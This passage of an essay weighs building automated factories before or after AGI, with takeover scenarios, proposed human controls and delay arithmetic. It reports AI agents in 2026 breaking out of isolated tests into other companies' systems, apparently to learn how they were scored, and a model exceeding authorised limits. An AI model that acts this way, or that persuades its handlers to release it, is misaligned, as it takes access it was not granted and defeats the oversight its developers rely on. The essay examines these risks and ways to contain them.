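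A serious objection to building factories first is that a hostile AI that gained control of the data centre running a billion Autofacs would have a billion workshops and robots at once. A company that avoided AGI for 20 years could spend that time building the machinery a later AGI would need.

The problem still arises if AI comes first, because its owners would want it to build factories too. The order affects when people lose control of it. An AI that comes first has to wait for the factories or persuade people to build them, and meanwhile people may notice its intentions and switch it off. An AI that arrives in a fully automated economy might not have to wait.

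The waiting period might offer less protection than it seems. An AI could pay people to work for it without their knowing what the work was for. Bostrom thought a superintelligence on an isolated computer might persuade its handlers to release it, even if it could communicate only by text. An AI could also cooperate with a government that expected to benefit. Its physical dependence on people gives them time to respond, but only if they recognise the danger and agree to act.

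Factory designers could preserve some of this protection:

- Factories could keep importing their chips from a few plants that people control.
- Each site could have a power switch that no computer can operate.
- Different companies could run the mines, chip plants and factories on separate computer systems, so that taking over one wouldn't bring control of the rest.
- Machines could accept new designs only after people had approved them.

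Competitors who left out these protections would grow faster. The protections would also have to work against an opponent more intelligent than the people who designed them. Keeping chip plants under human control seems the most useful protection, because nobody can build replacements quickly, but an AI that already had enough computers could go years without new ones.

### Using limited AI instead

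People might get most of the benefits of AI without building an independent mind. Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describes a future in which many AI services each do a limited task. For a new factory, one service might design a gearbox, another test the design, and a third plan production. People would choose the project and decide whether to go ahead. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligence could, including developing better services, without any one system pursuing its own plans.

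The physicist Anthony Aguirre makes a related proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks the danger comes from combining high intelligence, generality and autonomy in the same system. A program that predicts how proteins fold is highly capable, but only at that task. A self-driving car acts on its own but can't do scientific research. Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power used for the largest systems and make companies liable for harm done by systems that combine all three. People could then develop powerful tools without building AGI.

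This would suit an industrial economy, since factory work is mostly repeated tasks with clear results. It also fits Drexler's production lines of simple machines. But the tools would have to work together, and the system coordinating them might become a general agent even if none of its parts was one.

Competition would push companies toward AI that acts for itself. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such systems will usually be more useful than systems that only advise people, and will learn better because they can choose what to try next. Suppose a factory makes 1,000 small decisions a day and a person takes a minute to approve each one. The approvals would take almost 17 hours, or the whole working day of two people. A rival that let its AI decide would save their wages and avoid the delay.

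Limited AI is still possible. Laws already stop companies from doing many profitable things, and liability could make an independent system more expensive than one that waits for approval. People might also approve a plan for the whole day instead of each decision. But every major country would have to enforce similar rules, because the gains from autonomy would grow as the machines became faster.

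People could still misuse limited AI. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, argues that the basic problem is how much power a system gives people, whether or not it obeys them. A perfectly obedient tool could design a plague for a doomsday cult or weapons for a dictator. The tools would therefore need secure ownership as well as limited independence, and so would self-replicating factories.

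### Going faster or slower

Even if people can't change the order much, they may be able to change the speed. Hanson, in *Tiptoe Or Dash To Future?*, compares two kinds of danger. Someone crossing a yard in the rain should run, because less time outside means getting less wet, while someone crossing a minefield should go slowly and watch their step.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes state risks from step risks. State risks, such as an asteroid hitting the Earth or a reckless leader starting a nuclear war, are present every year, so the total risk grows the longer people remain vulnerable. A step risk, such as the risk from building the first superintelligence, comes from making a transition and doesn't grow just because people wait.

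Suppose people would be safe from the first kind of risk once the economy was 100 times larger. This would take about 115 years at 4% growth, which Hanson takes as the current rate, and about 58 years at 8%. If the yearly risk were 0.1% in both cases, faster growth would reduce the total risk from about 11% to 6%. Hanson also worries that a slow economy could run out of today's resources before it learned to use others. But faster growth would give thoughtful people less time to consider each new technology. He guesses that faster growth is better but calls the question open.

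His reasoning is more convincing for ordinary economic growth than for superintelligence. Doubling the growth rate halves the number of years in which someone could start a nuclear war. But a company builds its first superintelligence only once, however fast the economy grows, and hurrying could make that attempt more dangerous.

The cost of waiting can be compared with the benefit in one inequality. A delay of T years is worthwhile if

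(p₀ − p_T)L > T(B + rL)

p₀ is the chance of an AI catastrophe without a delay, and p_T is the chance after a delay. L is the value that a catastrophe would destroy, B is the value people lose each year without abundance, and r is the yearly chance of some other catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented. The formula is an approximation for delays that are short compared with the future at stake.

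Dividing by T and L shows that each year of delay has to reduce the risk by B/L + r. Suppose a year of life is worth 1 now and 2 with abundance, and people have 40 years left on average. The loss per person is then 1 for each year of delay and 80 for a catastrophe. The next table leaves out r, which would add the same amount to every row.

| What counts as lost | Reduction needed per year of delay | For a ten-year delay |
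|---|---|---|
| The 40 remaining years of people alive today | 1.25 percentage points | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 years of human life, including future generations | 0.05 points | 0.5 points |
| 1,400 years for each person alive today, if superintelligence could prevent ageing | 0.8 points | 8 points |

The third row includes the roughly 0.75% of people who die each year and would miss the longer lives. A person who cares about future generations should therefore accept a long delay for a small improvement in safety, while someone who counts only people alive now would need a much larger improvement to accept the same delay.

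Bostrom explores the second view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. If people could expect to live another 1,400 years if superintelligence succeeded and 40 years without it, building it would raise their life expectancy even with a 97% chance of catastrophe. He still finds that the best plan is often to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully, because safety work may be most productive when the finished system can be studied.

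The arithmetic behind the 97% figure is correct, but it assumes that a superintelligence could prevent ageing, and it gives no weight to people not yet born. It also compares building superintelligence now with never building it, which makes even a terrible gamble look attractive. Delaying by a few years would do far less harm than never building it. Many people would also refuse a 97% chance of dying this year in return for a small chance of a very long life, and they might object to a company taking that gamble for them.

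Factories that brought abundance without AGI would make B much smaller, because people would already have the goods and would be waiting mainly for better medicine. In the first row of the table, even a small reduction in AI risk would then justify a delay. *Superintelligence 27* makes a similar point about medicine. If people had a fair chance of living much longer without superintelligence, those who care only about the present generation would have more to lose and less reason to hurry.

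### The calls to slow down in 2026

Bostrom advised building superintelligence soon, but only with great care, and events in 2026 suggest that AI companies can't yet meet that condition. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of the AI company Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests that people had misconfigured, Anadolu Agency reported in July.

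These agents weren't trying to take over the world. METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. But the agents were far less capable than a superintelligence, and their developers still failed to contain them. That failure is a reason to raise the estimate of a, the risk of going first with AI, by more than the estimate of the risk from factories. It also counts against putting similar agents in charge of factories.

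Some people building AI now want to slow down. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators regardless of what other companies did. According to the news agency ANI, Altman agreed about the need to slow down and promised that OpenAI would accept them too. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned the same month and warned that AI could kill everyone.

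Others disagree. Zuckerberg suggested that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. He and six technology companies did sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but no court can enforce it.

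OpenAI has done more than make promises. It paused the training of its most capable models in September after agents again got past its restrictions, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. A short pause to fix a known fault is easy to justify. Even in the first row of the table above, a four-week delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by only about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile.

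A pause of several years would be much harder to maintain. Semafor reported that in February Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If only one company stops, the world gains little time and the most careful company may fall behind. Coordination between companies is therefore the most important of Amodei's proposals for anyone who wants a long delay.

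A slowdown that applied only to the most capable general AI would favour the factory route, because engineers could keep improving specialised robots and factory software. But the slowdown would probably have to last more than a decade for factories to bring abundance first, and the pauses so far have lasted weeks.
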